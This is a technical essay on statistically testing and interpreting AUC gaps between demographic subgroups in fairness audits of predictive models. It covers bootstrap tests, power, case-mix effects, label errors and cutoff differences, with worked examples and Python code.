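Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups. When they divided 5,000 simulated people among 5 to 150 groups, every measure overstated the true variation, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. They worked with proportions such as accuracy, but the same argument applies to AUC. An audit could therefore report larger gaps between 40 languages than between 15 age bands even when the true variation is the same.

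An ordinary bootstrap interval does not solve the problem, because resampling adds noise to the noise already in the sample. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal performance and computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between them. None of the intervals contained the true value, zero. After they corrected for both sources of noise, more than 99% did. They then applied the correction to a model that predicts income from US census data, and differences in the true positive rate by race and by age no longer looked significant.

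### The recentred bootstrap test

Lotfinia and colleagues use a test that compares the observed gap with the gaps chance would produce among equal groups:

1. Compute each group's AUC, and subtract the lowest from the highest to get the observed gap.
2. Draw people with replacement from the whole test set until the sample is as large as the original, and compute each group's AUC again.
3. From each group's new AUC, subtract its original AUC.
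4. Subtract the lowest of these changes from the highest. This is the recentred gap.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a total of 1,000 times, leaving out any sample in which a group has no positives or no negatives.
6. Compute p = (1 + number of recentred gaps at least as large as the observed gap) / (1 + number of samples used).

Suppose three groups have AUCs of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.77, a gap of 0.07. In one bootstrap sample they have 0.83, 0.82 and 0.78. The changes are −0.01, +0.02 and +0.01, so the recentred gap is 0.03. If 210 of the 1,000 recentred gaps are 0.07 or more, p is 211 / 1,001, or 0.21.

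Step 3 removes the existing differences between the groups' AUCs but keeps the noise in each AUC, including the extra noise in small groups. The average recentred gap therefore estimates the gap expected from chance alone. Without this step, the bootstrap gaps would cluster around or above the observed gap and would not show what gaps to expect if the groups had equal AUCs. Adding 1 to both counts prevents a p-value of zero.

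In Python, with one row per record and a column that identifies the person:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score

def group_aucs(d):
    return d.groupby("group").apply(
        lambda g: roc_auc_score(g["outcome"], g["score"]))

observed = group_aucs(data)
gap = observed.max() - observed.min()

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
rows_of = data.groupby("person").indices
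people = list(rows_of)
chance_gaps = []
for _ in range(1000):
    drawn = rng.integers(len(people), size=len(people))
    sample = data.iloc[np.concatenate([rows_of[people[i]] for i in drawn])]
    classes = sample.groupby("group")["outcome"].nunique()
    if len(classes) < len(observed) or classes.min() < 2:
        continue
    change = group_aucs(sample) - observed
    chance_gaps.append(change.max() - change.min())

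p = (1 + sum(g >= gap for g in chance_gaps)) / (1 + len(chance_gaps))
```

### Repeated records from one person

The code draws people and includes all the records of each person drawn. This matters because many test sets contain several records per person. Two X-rays of the same patient tend to get similar scores, so they provide less information than X-rays of two different patients.

Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race of patients in a large set of chest X-rays, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. At the 5% level, a test that resampled patients flagged 6% of AUC gaps as significant, while one that treated every image as independent flagged 13%. For gaps in the false positive rate, the figures were 5% and 52%.

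### Correcting for many comparisons

An analyst who tests 20 gaps at the 5% level should expect one false alarm if there are no real differences. The Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be below 5% divided by the number of tests. Holm's version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, is less strict because only the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 20. The next has to be below 0.05 / 19, and so on until one fails. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Lotfinia and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged gaps. It misses fewer real gaps, so it suits a first screening whose findings someone will check again.

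Running fewer tests also helps. Ten groups form 45 pairs, but comparing each group with people outside it takes only ten tests. When a group combines several attributes, Sutariya and Petersen compare it with people who differ on all of them, for example women under 25 with men of 25 or over. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because the groups that look worst do so partly by chance.

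AUCs can vary widely across subgroups even when few of the differences are statistically significant. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a clustering algorithm to divide 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 subgroups. The AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, but only the subgroup with the lowest AUC differed significantly from the rest. This seems inconsistent with some of the paper's confidence intervals. For example, another subgroup had an AUC of 0.79 ± 0.02, while the model's overall AUC was about 0.85.

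### The smallest detectable gap

A test that finds nothing may have had little chance of finding anything. Each result should therefore come with the smallest observed gap that the test would have flagged. For two groups this is the 95% margin, 0.12 in the example with 20 positives. For the recentred bootstrap test, Lotfinia and colleagues use

smallest flagged gap = average recentred gap + 1.645 × standard deviation of the recentred gaps

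At one hospital, where none of the 117 models had a significant gap in AUC between race groups, the median of this value was 0.082.

If the true gap equals the margin, the test will miss it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.17 in the example. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the power of their test by shuffling race and then adding random noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test flagged 25% of the gaps when the noise produced a median gap of 0.042, and 64% when the median gap was 0.078.

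Hanley and McNeil published sample sizes for planning such a comparison. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs:

| True AUCs | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.80 | 158 | 158 |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.80 and 0.85 | 463 | 463 |

Detecting an AUC gap of 0.05 takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a gap of 0.10. A gap of a given size is easier to detect between high AUCs than between low ones.

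A model may work better in one group than in the other even if the AUC gap is not significant. If the smaller group in the example had an AUC 0.02 below the larger group's, the 95% interval for the true difference would run from 0.14 lower to 0.10 higher, a range that includes both equal performance and a serious shortfall.

To support a claim that the AUCs are equal, an analyst needs an equivalence test, which Lotfinia and colleagues recommend for future work. The analyst chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance, say 0.05, and then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. In the example, the interval extends 0.10 on either side of the observed difference, so the groups would fail this test even if their observed AUCs were identical.

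### Searching for the worst subgroup

Noise is a bigger problem when software searches through thousands of groups for the one with the lowest AUC. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) built a tool for such searches, in which a group can combine up to four characteristics, such as sex, age and marital status. They split each of several public datasets into four equal parts, one each for training a model, searching for weak groups, testing their significance and evaluating the results.

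The table shows averages over the top five groups from each of two searches. The basic search looked for the lowest AUCs among groups of at least 20 people. The other search favoured large groups with a balanced mix of positives and negatives, and removed redundant groups and those that failed a significance test. The shortfall is how far a group's AUC was below the overall AUC.

| Dataset | Records | Basic search: group size | Basic search: shortfall | Basic search: significant | Full search: group size | Full search: shortfall |
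|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 0.05 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 0.06 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 22 | 0.83 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 0.16 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 0.12 |
| Approval | 690 | 29 | 0.64 | 0 of 5 | none found | none found |

The basic search found very large AUC shortfalls in tiny groups, but almost none were statistically significant. In these groups, about 95% of members were in the same class. A group of 25 might have 24 positives and one negative, so its AUC depends on where that one person ranks. If the negative has the highest score, the AUC is zero.

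The significance test draws 1,000 random groups with the same numbers of positives and negatives as the group being tested and counts how many have an AUC at least as low. Siegl and colleagues then apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which is stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg and remains valid when groups overlap.

In simulations, Siegl and colleagues found that a group's size does not shift its AUC on average, but that small groups give noisier values. AUC did change slightly with the ratio of positives to negatives, because of how they varied that ratio. They gave each simulated person an underlying normal variable and counted those above a threshold as positives. Raising the threshold makes positives rarer and more extreme, so it changes the distribution of scores within each class as well as the ratio.

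### Audits that fail without warning

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built a procedure for auditing medical risk models and then tried to make each part of it fail. They generated synthetic cohorts of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, so they knew which problems were present, and compared groups by 15 attributes, including race, age, income and housing. They reported AUC gaps but tested only the gap in error rates, defined as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Small numbers of positives limit tests of either the AUC gap or the error-rate gap.

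For each attribute, they used the number of positives in the smallest group to estimate the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the observed gap was below this limit. The gap for age averaged 0.113 and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positives, and the limit was 0.33, so the result did not show that the model performed equally well across age groups. The limit is a rough guide, since seven of the 12 attributes with gaps below it were still significant for all 16 diseases. Even so, the gap divided by its limit predicted how often an attribute would be significant much better than the raw gap did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.56.

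The audit also included a monitor that raised an alarm when a gap widened over time. At the middle of three alarm settings, it detected 40 of 48 artificial deteriorations and gave 27 false alarms. The errors depended much more on the random draw of patients than on the disease. One of the three sets of cohorts produced all the false alarms, and another produced seven of the eight misses. A hospital that tunes such an alarm on one population therefore cannot assume it will work on another.

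The most misleading failure was in a diagnostic meant to identify the cause of a gap. It altered the features thought to stand in for group membership, such as those linked to poverty, and measured how much the predictions changed. With the right features and only one cause present, it was correct in all 144 cases. Roy and colleagues then gave it unrelated features in 48 cases where the model was at fault, and it never identified the model as the cause. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the gap to errors in the recorded outcomes in the other 12. These false results looked the same in the output as correct ones. Roy and colleagues recommend that an audit always list the features it examined, the number of positives in the smallest group, and the smallest gap it could have detected.

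## Telling a weaker model from a different mix of people

An AUC gap too large to be due to chance can have several causes. The model may have learned less about one group, perhaps because the training data contained few of its members. The people in that group may also be harder to tell apart, so even the best possible model would have a lower AUC there.

### When perfect predictions give unequal AUCs

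Take two new groups, C and D, of 100 people each. In group C, half the people have a 10% risk of the outcome and half have a 90% risk. In group D, the two risks are 40% and 60%. Both groups have a base rate of 50%, and the model predicts every person's risk exactly. The expected counts are:

| Group | Predicted risk | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| C | 10% | 5 | 45 |
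| D | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| D | 40% | 20 | 30 |

Each group has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a positive and a negative, and a pair with tied scores counts as half. In group C, the positive has the higher score in 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs and the same score in 450, so the AUC is (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90. In group D, the positive has the higher score in 900 pairs and the same score in 1,200, so the AUC is (900 + 600) / 2,500 = 0.60.

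The gap of 0.30 comes entirely from case mix, which is how features, and therefore risk, are distributed within a group. More training data from group D would not narrow it, because the model already predicts everyone's risk correctly. Case mix matters a lot when analysts compare age bands. Age is often a strong predictor, but it can do little to separate people who are all between 60 and 65, so the AUC within a narrow band tends to be lower than the AUC for all ages.

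### Label shift, covariate shift and the direction of cause

Two idealized cases help to predict whether groups with different base rates should have the same AUC:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every group | Features among positives, and features among negatives | Risk of people with the same features |
| Differs between groups | Base rate | Mix of features |
| AUC of a model that ignores group | Same | Usually differs |
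| Calibration of a model that ignores group | Differs | Same, if the model predicts risks correctly |

Groups A and B are an example of label shift, and groups C and D fit covariate shift. Base rates can differ under covariate shift too, if one group has more people with high-risk features. A correct model then uses those features to predict the difference in base rates.

Van Amsterdam argues that the direction of cause and effect determines which case to expect. He assumes that causes produce their effects in the same way everywhere and that only the frequency of the causes varies. A diagnostic model usually predicts a cause from its effects. For example, a heart attack causes chest pain and changes in an electrocardiogram whether the patient is at a general practice or a hospital. If the two settings differ only in how common heart attacks are, the difference is label shift, and the AUC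 should stay the same.

A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. Patients at a specialist clinic may be older than patients elsewhere, but two people with the same risk factors should have the same risk in either place. Under this kind of change, called covariate shift, a perfectly calibrated model should stay calibrated, but its AUC can change. Some features are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If the proportion of smokers changes, AUC and calibration can both change.

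Van Amsterdam's simulation of a prognostic model shows that AUC can differ even between settings with equal base rates. The average risk is 33% at both the general practice and the hospital, but the standard deviation of risk is 12 percentage points at the practice and 8 at the hospital. A perfect model would have an AUC of 0.65 at the practice and 0.61 at the hospital. In the screening programme, where the average risk is 9%, its AUC would be 0.70.

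On this account, a prognostic model's AUC gap between groups is less worrying than a diagnostic model's, and its calibration gap is more worrying. If both AUC and calibration are the same in two settings, van Amsterdam takes this as a sign that the settings hardly differ, and so as weak evidence that the model would perform well in a setting that did differ.

#### How well the evidence supports this

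To test the theory, van Amsterdam used a published review of cardiovascular models that other researchers had validated on new patients. The data covered 1,170 validations of 342 models. For each one, the change in AUC was measured relative to how far the original AUC was above chance:

relative change = (new AUC − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

A model whose AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.74, for example, has a relative change of −0.2. The theory predicts that these changes vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic models. Their variance was 8.2 times as high for prognostic models, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 15.1.

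This is weaker support than the number of validations suggests, because only 16 of them tested diagnostic models, and those 16 covered 11 models. The statistical test assumes that the validations are independent, although many tested the same model. The review had no numerical data on calibration, so half of the theory remains untested. Van Amsterdam also acknowledges that treating every diagnostic model as predicting a cause from its effects may be too crude. Many diagnostic models include age, which can be a cause of the disease.

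Systematic reviews of diagnostic tests also provide evidence against stable AUCs, because they have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with the base rate. This variation, called the spectrum effect, can come from differences in severity, like those between a hospital's patients and a family doctor's. If group B's positives in the running example were milder cases, with a mean score of 1 instead of 1.5, its AUC would be Φ(1 / √2) = 0.76 instead of 0.856, even if the model read every symptom correctly.

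The theory is about clinics, and applying it to demographic groups also requires assuming that causes work the same way in each group. Heart attacks, for example, can have different symptoms in women and men. A model that had mostly learned men's symptoms would have a lower AUC for women, and the lower AUC would reflect a real weakness in the model.

### Which differences between groups lead to unequal performance

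In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to subgroups of a population. They draw causal graphs of how features, outcome and group membership are related, and work out how the best possible model would perform in each group. Such a model gives the exact risk for each combination of the features it uses, so its errors are not due to a small sample or poor training.

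The graphs describe four basic differences between groups, and two more graphs combine them:

| Difference | What varies between groups | What explains a performance gap, if the model ignores group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Mix of features | Features |
| Outcome shift | Risk of people with the same features | Neither features nor outcome alone |
| Label shift | Base rate | Outcome |
| Presentation shift | Features of people with the same outcome | Neither features nor outcome alone |
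| Covariate and outcome shift together | Mix of features, and risk given features | Neither features nor outcome alone |
| Label and presentation shift together | Base rate, and features given outcome | Neither features nor outcome alone |

None of the graphs guarantees that the best model performs equally well in every group on every measure. Label shift comes closest, since it guarantees equal true and false positive rates at any shared cutoff, but only if the model ignores group membership. Under label shift, AUC is equal across groups even if the best model uses group membership, because doing so only adds a constant to each group's log-odds. This changes the error rates at a shared cutoff but not the ranking within a group.

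Outcome shift is a reason to let the model use group membership or to train a separate model for each group. If people with the same features have different risks in different groups, a model that ignores group membership averages those risks, so its predictions will be wrong for at least one group.

### Comparing a group with similar people from the whole population

A gap that comes from case mix should disappear when the comparison is between groups with the same mix. Pfohl and colleagues do this by weighting the test data. For AUC and one group, the procedure is:

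1. Choose what to control for: the features, the outcome or the model's score.
2. Train a second model to estimate, from the chosen variable, the chance that a person belongs to the group.
3. Compute the AUC over the whole population, using that chance as each person's weight. People who resemble the group's members count more.
4. Compute the ordinary AUC within the group.
5. Subtract the weighted AUC from the group's AUC, and use a bootstrap to get a confidence interval for the difference.

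A difference near zero means that people elsewhere with the same mix of the chosen variable have about the same AUC. Suppose groups E and F have 1,000 people each, spread over four levels of risk that the model again predicts exactly:

| Risk | People in group E | People in group F | Weight (share who are in F) | Weighted population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 400 | 0.8 | 400 |
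| 60% | 100 | 400 | 0.8 | 400 |
| 90% | 400 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |

The AUC is 0.888 in group E, 0.708 in group F and 0.825 in the whole population. Without weights, group F's AUC is 0.117 below the population's. After weighting, the population has the same mix of risks as group F, so its AUC falls to 0.708, the same as group F's.

#### Results on census data

Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census records from California, comparing six racial and ethnic groups on two prediction tasks. The first was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, using records of about 950,000 people. The share who did ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. The second was to predict which people with low incomes had public health insurance. The base rate for that task ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

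For income, features such as occupation, education and working hours explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race or ethnicity as a feature improved predictions only slightly. For health insurance, adding it improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other features did not generally explain the differences. The income results are closer to covariate shift, while the insurance results suggest that people with the same recorded features had different chances of being insured depending on their group.

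One result points to a problem with the model instead. In the income task, predictions for the smallest group, "Other", were miscalibrated when the model did not use race or ethnicity. Adding race or ethnicity as a feature did not fix this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted the group poorly because so few people, less than 1% of the data, belonged to it.

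#### How weighting can hide a bad fit

The weighted comparison asks only whether similar people get similar results, and a bad model can treat similar people equally badly. Suppose that a model cannot tell the 40% and 60% levels apart in groups E and F, and predicts 50% for both. The AUCs become:

| | Correct model | Model that merges two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Group E | 0.888 | 0.884 |
| Group F | 0.708 | 0.644 |
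| Population weighted to match F | 0.708 | 0.644 |
| Difference between F and the weighted population | 0 | 0 |

The mistake barely lowers group E's AUC, because few of its members are at the two middle levels, but it lowers group F's by 0.064. Controlling for features gives a difference of zero for both models. An analyst who took zero to mean that the gap was unavoidable would miss an error that mainly affects one group. Pfohl and colleagues warn of this, and add that controlling for the score has a similar weakness, because a poorly fitted model can still be equally well calibrated in every group.

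The method also provides little information when the groups' risks barely overlap. Nobody in group C has the same risk as anyone in group D, so a population weighted to match group D would consist only of group D, and the difference would be zero however bad the model was.

### The AUC that a group's predicted risks imply

A simpler check for case mix needs only the predicted probabilities. If they are correct, they determine what the AUC should be. Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016), in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, call this expected value the model-based concordance. For people with predicted risks p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

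expected AUC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) × cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

Both sums run over every ordered pair of different people in the group. The product pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the chance that person i is a positive and person j is a negative. The number cᵢⱼ is 1 if person i has the higher predicted risk, ½ if the risks are equal, and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use the recorded outcomes. It gives 0.90 for group C and 0.60 for group D.

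Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, extend the idea to the whole ROC curve and prove that the area under their curve equals the model-based concordance. They count each person partly as a positive, with weight p, and partly as a negative, with weight 1 − p. This makes the calculation easy in Python:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score

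for name, rows in data.groupby("group"):
    p = rows["probability"].to_numpy()
    expected = roc_auc_score(
        np.repeat([1, 0], len(p)),
        np.tile(p, 2),
        sample_weight=np.concatenate([p, 1 - p]))
    observed = roc_auc_score(rows["outcome"], p)
    print(name, expected, observed)
```

If two groups' expected AUCs differ as much as their observed AUCs do, case mix alone can explain the observed gap. If a group's observed AUC is well below its expected AUC, the features predict the outcome less well in that group than the model's predicted probabilities imply.

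Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one normally distributed feature. They vary how widely the feature is spread in a new population and how strongly it affects the outcome there:

| Spread of the feature | Strength of its effect | Observed AUC | Expected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Same | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Half | Same | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Same | Half | 0.641 | 0.740 |
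| Half | Half | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The two middle rows have the same observed AUC for different reasons. Halving the spread makes people more alike but leaves the model correct, whereas halving the effect makes the model overconfident, so the observed and expected AUCs differ by 0.10.

Two groups can also have equal AUCs when the model predicts less well than it should in one of them. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) reports a simulation in which a model had an AUC of 0.92 both in the population it came from and in a new one. The new population was more varied, which would have raised the AUC to 0.96 on its own, but the feature had a weaker effect there, which cancelled the gain.

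The check can miss base-rate errors. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that adding a constant to everyone's log-odds barely changes the expected ROC curve, so an analyst should also compare the average predicted risk with the group's base rate. They prove that the model is calibrated if these averages match and the observed and expected curves coincide at every point. The proof does not cover curves that only have equal areas under them.

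#### Small groups

The expected AUC is less noisy than the observed one, which makes it appealing for small groups. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) developed a version for this purpose in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*. They correct each group's predictions with an offset and a slope, then compute the expected AUC from the corrected predictions. They estimate the offsets and slopes from all groups together so that extreme values move towards the average.

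In a simulation of 40 hospitals with 200 patients each, the method's typical error was 0.028, compared with 0.047 for the ordinary AUC. But it pulled the hospitals' estimated AUCs closer together. The estimate averaged 0.715 for the hospital with the lowest true AUC, 0.664, and 0.770 for the one with the highest, 0.803. This may be a good tradeoff for estimating each hospital's AUC, but in a comparison of demographic groups it would understate the gap and make the model seem to predict better for the worst-served group than it does. Estimating how much groups vary also takes about ten groups, and many comparisons have fewer.

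### Fitting a model to one group alone

The expected AUC comes from the model's own predictions, so it cannot show whether a different model would do better. The model that merged two risk levels is calibrated, because half the people it gives a 50% risk are positives. Its expected and observed AUCs in group F are both 0.644. But a new model trained only on group F, with the same features, could learn to separate the two levels and reach 0.708.

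For this check, an analyst trains a model on part of the group's data and computes its AUC on the rest, using the same people to score the original model. Nieboer and colleagues compared refitted models with expected AUCs in 15 sets of patients with brain injuries. They built a model on one set to predict death within six months from age, movement responses and the reaction of the pupils. Its AUC was 0.71 there and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in the other 14 sets. Four of these show how the numbers can differ:

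| Patient set | Observed AUC | Expected AUC | AUC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, the three numbers are nearly equal. The AUC is slightly lower than in the original set because the patients are more alike, and refitting does not help. In HIT I, the observed AUC is about the same as the original 0.71, so it gives no sign of a problem. But refitting raises it by 0.07, because the model was giving the features the wrong weights.

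PHARMOS has the lowest AUC, well below the expected value. Refitting the model raises it by only 0.02, so the AUC is low because the three features predict death less well in this set, not because the model is faulty. In APOE, the features predict death much better than the model implies, and the original model already ranks patients as well as a refitted one.

Nieboer and colleagues computed the refitted AUCs on the same patients they used for refitting, which makes the AUCs somewhat too high, especially in small groups, where a flexible model can fit noise. *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* corrects for this. It tested an existing model that predicts whether a tumour will disappear completely after treatment. In 348 patients, 73 of whom had this outcome, the model's AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.78 in an earlier validation. Refitting the model with the same six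 features gave an AUC of 0.63, or 0.60 after correction. The original model's weights therefore did not cause the lower AUC, and better predictions for these patients would probably need different features.

Neither check can show what a missing feature would add. Group D's predicted risks of 40% and 60% might be averages over people whose risks would be 10% or 90% if the model also used a certain blood test. The model would still be calibrated, and its expected AUC and the AUC of a model refitted without the blood test would both be 0.60, but adding the test would raise the AUC to 0.90. A developer who chose features because they worked well in group C could easily overlook such a test, so a gap may still be worth reducing even when both checks suggest that it comes from case mix.

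### Outcomes recorded wrongly or only for some people

All these comparisons assume the recorded outcomes are correct. If the records are less accurate in one group, that group's AUC will be wrong, and refitting will not reveal the problem because the new model learns from the same records.

When recording errors have nothing to do with the scores within each class, their effect on AUC follows a simple formula. Let m be the share of recorded negatives who are really positives, and q the share of recorded positives who are really negatives. Then

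recorded AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − m − q)

Suppose doctors miss a random fifth of the positives in both group A and group B, and make no other errors. In group A, 10 of every 60 recorded negatives are then really positives, and the AUC falls from 0.856 to 0.797. In group B, which has a lower base rate, only 2 of every 92 are, and the AUC falls from 0.856 to 0.848. The same miss rate has created an AUC gap of 0.05 between groups for which the model works equally well. The proof that AUC does not depend on the base rate no longer applies, because m, the share of recorded negatives that are really positives, varies with the base rate.

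Errors related to the scores can instead raise the AUC, which makes the model appear to work better. In the ten-person example, suppose nobody tests the positive with a low score of 0.36, so the records count this person as a negative. The four remaining positives then outscore the six recorded negatives in 22 of 24 pairs, and the AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

#### Groups that doctors test less often

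Many medical datasets record untested patients as negatives. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when doctors test one group less often than another, which they call disparate censorship. The difference may be justified if the group tested less often has less need of the test. They use "undertesting" for cases where people in one group are less likely to be tested than people in another group with the same risk.

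In a simulation study, researchers trained models on data that labeled missed diagnoses as negatives, then scored the models against the true outcomes. When the groups differed only in their mix of features, undertesting the higher-risk group created an AUC gap that grew with the number of missed positives. Undertesting the lower-risk group created a gap of at most 0.01, because that group had fewer positives to miss. Gaps also appeared when the features predicted the disease differently in the two groups but doctors did not adjust their testing to match. When the groups did not differ in either respect, undertesting created no gap in expectation, although the model could still underestimate risk in both groups.

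Chang and colleagues could measure these gaps because they knew who was really ill. In a real audit, the outcomes used to score the model usually have the same errors as those used to train it, so the recorded AUC gap may be larger or smaller than the true one.

To see whether testing rates differ in practice, researchers compared hospital admissions of white and Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a large dataset from a Boston hospital that is widely used to build medical models. Black patients were significantly less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison did not match patients by risk, so it does not prove that Black patients were undertested. But with fewer tests, the data for a model of blood infections, for instance, could include more undiagnosed cases among Black patients labeled negative.

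#### Leaving out people without a recorded outcome

Dropping untested patients avoids the false negatives, but it changes the case mix. Suppose doctors test only the people in groups E and F whose risk is 60% or more. Among those tested, the AUC of the correct model is 0.68 in group E and 0.61 in group F, compared with 0.89 and 0.71 among everyone. The gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.07 because the people who are easiest to rank as negatives are excluded, and group E had more of them. Lenders have the same problem when they know only whether approved applicants repaid their loans.

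The effect of selection depends on what it is based on. If people are selected only by outcome, as when researchers include every patient with a disease and a random tenth of those without it, the AUC stays the same. Pfohl and colleagues show that if people are selected only by their features, the best possible model fitted separately to each group's selected members remains calibrated for the whole group, though its AUC among the selected people can be different. If selection depends on both the outcome and group membership, even the best model of the selected data can be miscalibrated by different amounts in different groups. An analyst cannot detect this from the selected data alone, and has to know how people were selected or test a random sample of those left out.

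## Equal AUCs with unequal results at the cutoff in use

Suppose an analyst trusts the recorded outcomes and finds the same AUC in two groups. The model then ranks people equally well within each group, but the doctors or lenders who use it make decisions by comparing each score with a cutoff. Error rates at that cutoff can still differ between the groups, and even if they are equal, the decisions may benefit one group more than the other.

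### When all of one group's scores are higher

In the running example, groups A and B have the same error rates at every cutoff. Now suppose that something unrelated to the outcome, such as the type of scanner, adds 0.5 to every score in group B. The order of scores within the group stays the same, so its AUC is still 0.856. At the shared cutoff of 1.5, however, its error rates change:

| | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
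|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.856 | 50% | 6.7% |
| Group B, scores raised by 0.5 | 0.856 | 69% | 15.9% |

The model now raises more than twice as many false alarms among the negatives in group B as among those in group A, but it also finds more of group B's positives. This has the same effect as giving group B a lower cutoff.

#### A study of 133 medical imaging models

Lotfinia and colleagues investigated how often this happens with medical images. They used 702,206 images from ten public datasets and 13 public encoders, which are neural networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They trained 117 models on these numbers to detect findings such as pneumonia in chest X-rays, eight to detect malignant skin lesions and eight to detect glaucoma. Each model had a single cutoff for all groups, chosen to catch 80% of the positives in a validation set.

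Two of the chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, include patients' race. Each comes from one US hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups within each hospital, using the recentred bootstrap test:

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUC gap expected from chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
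| Median smallest AUC gap the test would flag | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Median gap in false positive rate expected from chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

In the typical MIMIC-CXR comparison, the highest and lowest false positive rates among race groups differed by 12 percentage points. In CheXpert, they differed by 6 points.

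The numbers of significant gaps, 0 and 107, differ partly because the test can detect smaller gaps in false positive rate than in AUC. The test could easily have missed a true AUC gap of 0.05 in MIMIC-CXR. Comparing the gaps with those expected from chance is more informative. The median AUC gap was 1.3 times the chance level in MIMIC-CXR and almost equal to it in CheXpert. The median gap in false positive rate was about three times the chance level in MIMIC-CXR and twice in CheXpert.

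If the cause is a shift in scores, the group with the lowest false positive rate should also have the lowest true positive rate. In MIMIC-CXR, one group had the lowest rate of both in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two orderings were unrelated. Among patients under 40, the models typically flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients. They also flagged 50% of X-rays with the finding for Hispanic patients and 70% for white patients. The evidence from CheXpert is weaker, with 48 models compared with an expected 39. No race gap in true positive rate was significant at either hospital, so the pattern is clearer in the order of the groups than in the size of the gaps.

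The choice of encoder made little difference. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders, some of them on equal numbers of images from each race group, and added one with random weights. None of the 299 models built on these encoders had a significant race gap in AUC at either hospital. Within hospitals, the median gap in false positive rate was 0.096 with race-balanced encoders, 0.093 with the random-weight one and 0.092 with the public ones. They therefore suggest checking each group's cutoff before retraining a model, although they did not test whether changing it would help.

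Combining the two hospitals' data with the other chest X-rays would have led to a different conclusion, because 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUC in the combined test set. All the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so differences between the hospitals could explain a gap between race groups.

Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 chest X-ray models had significant AUC gaps between age bands. Gaps between insurance types were significant in 59 models, but in none when patients were compared with others in the same age band. Gaps between women and men were significant in only one of five datasets, mostly for models that detect an enlarged heart.

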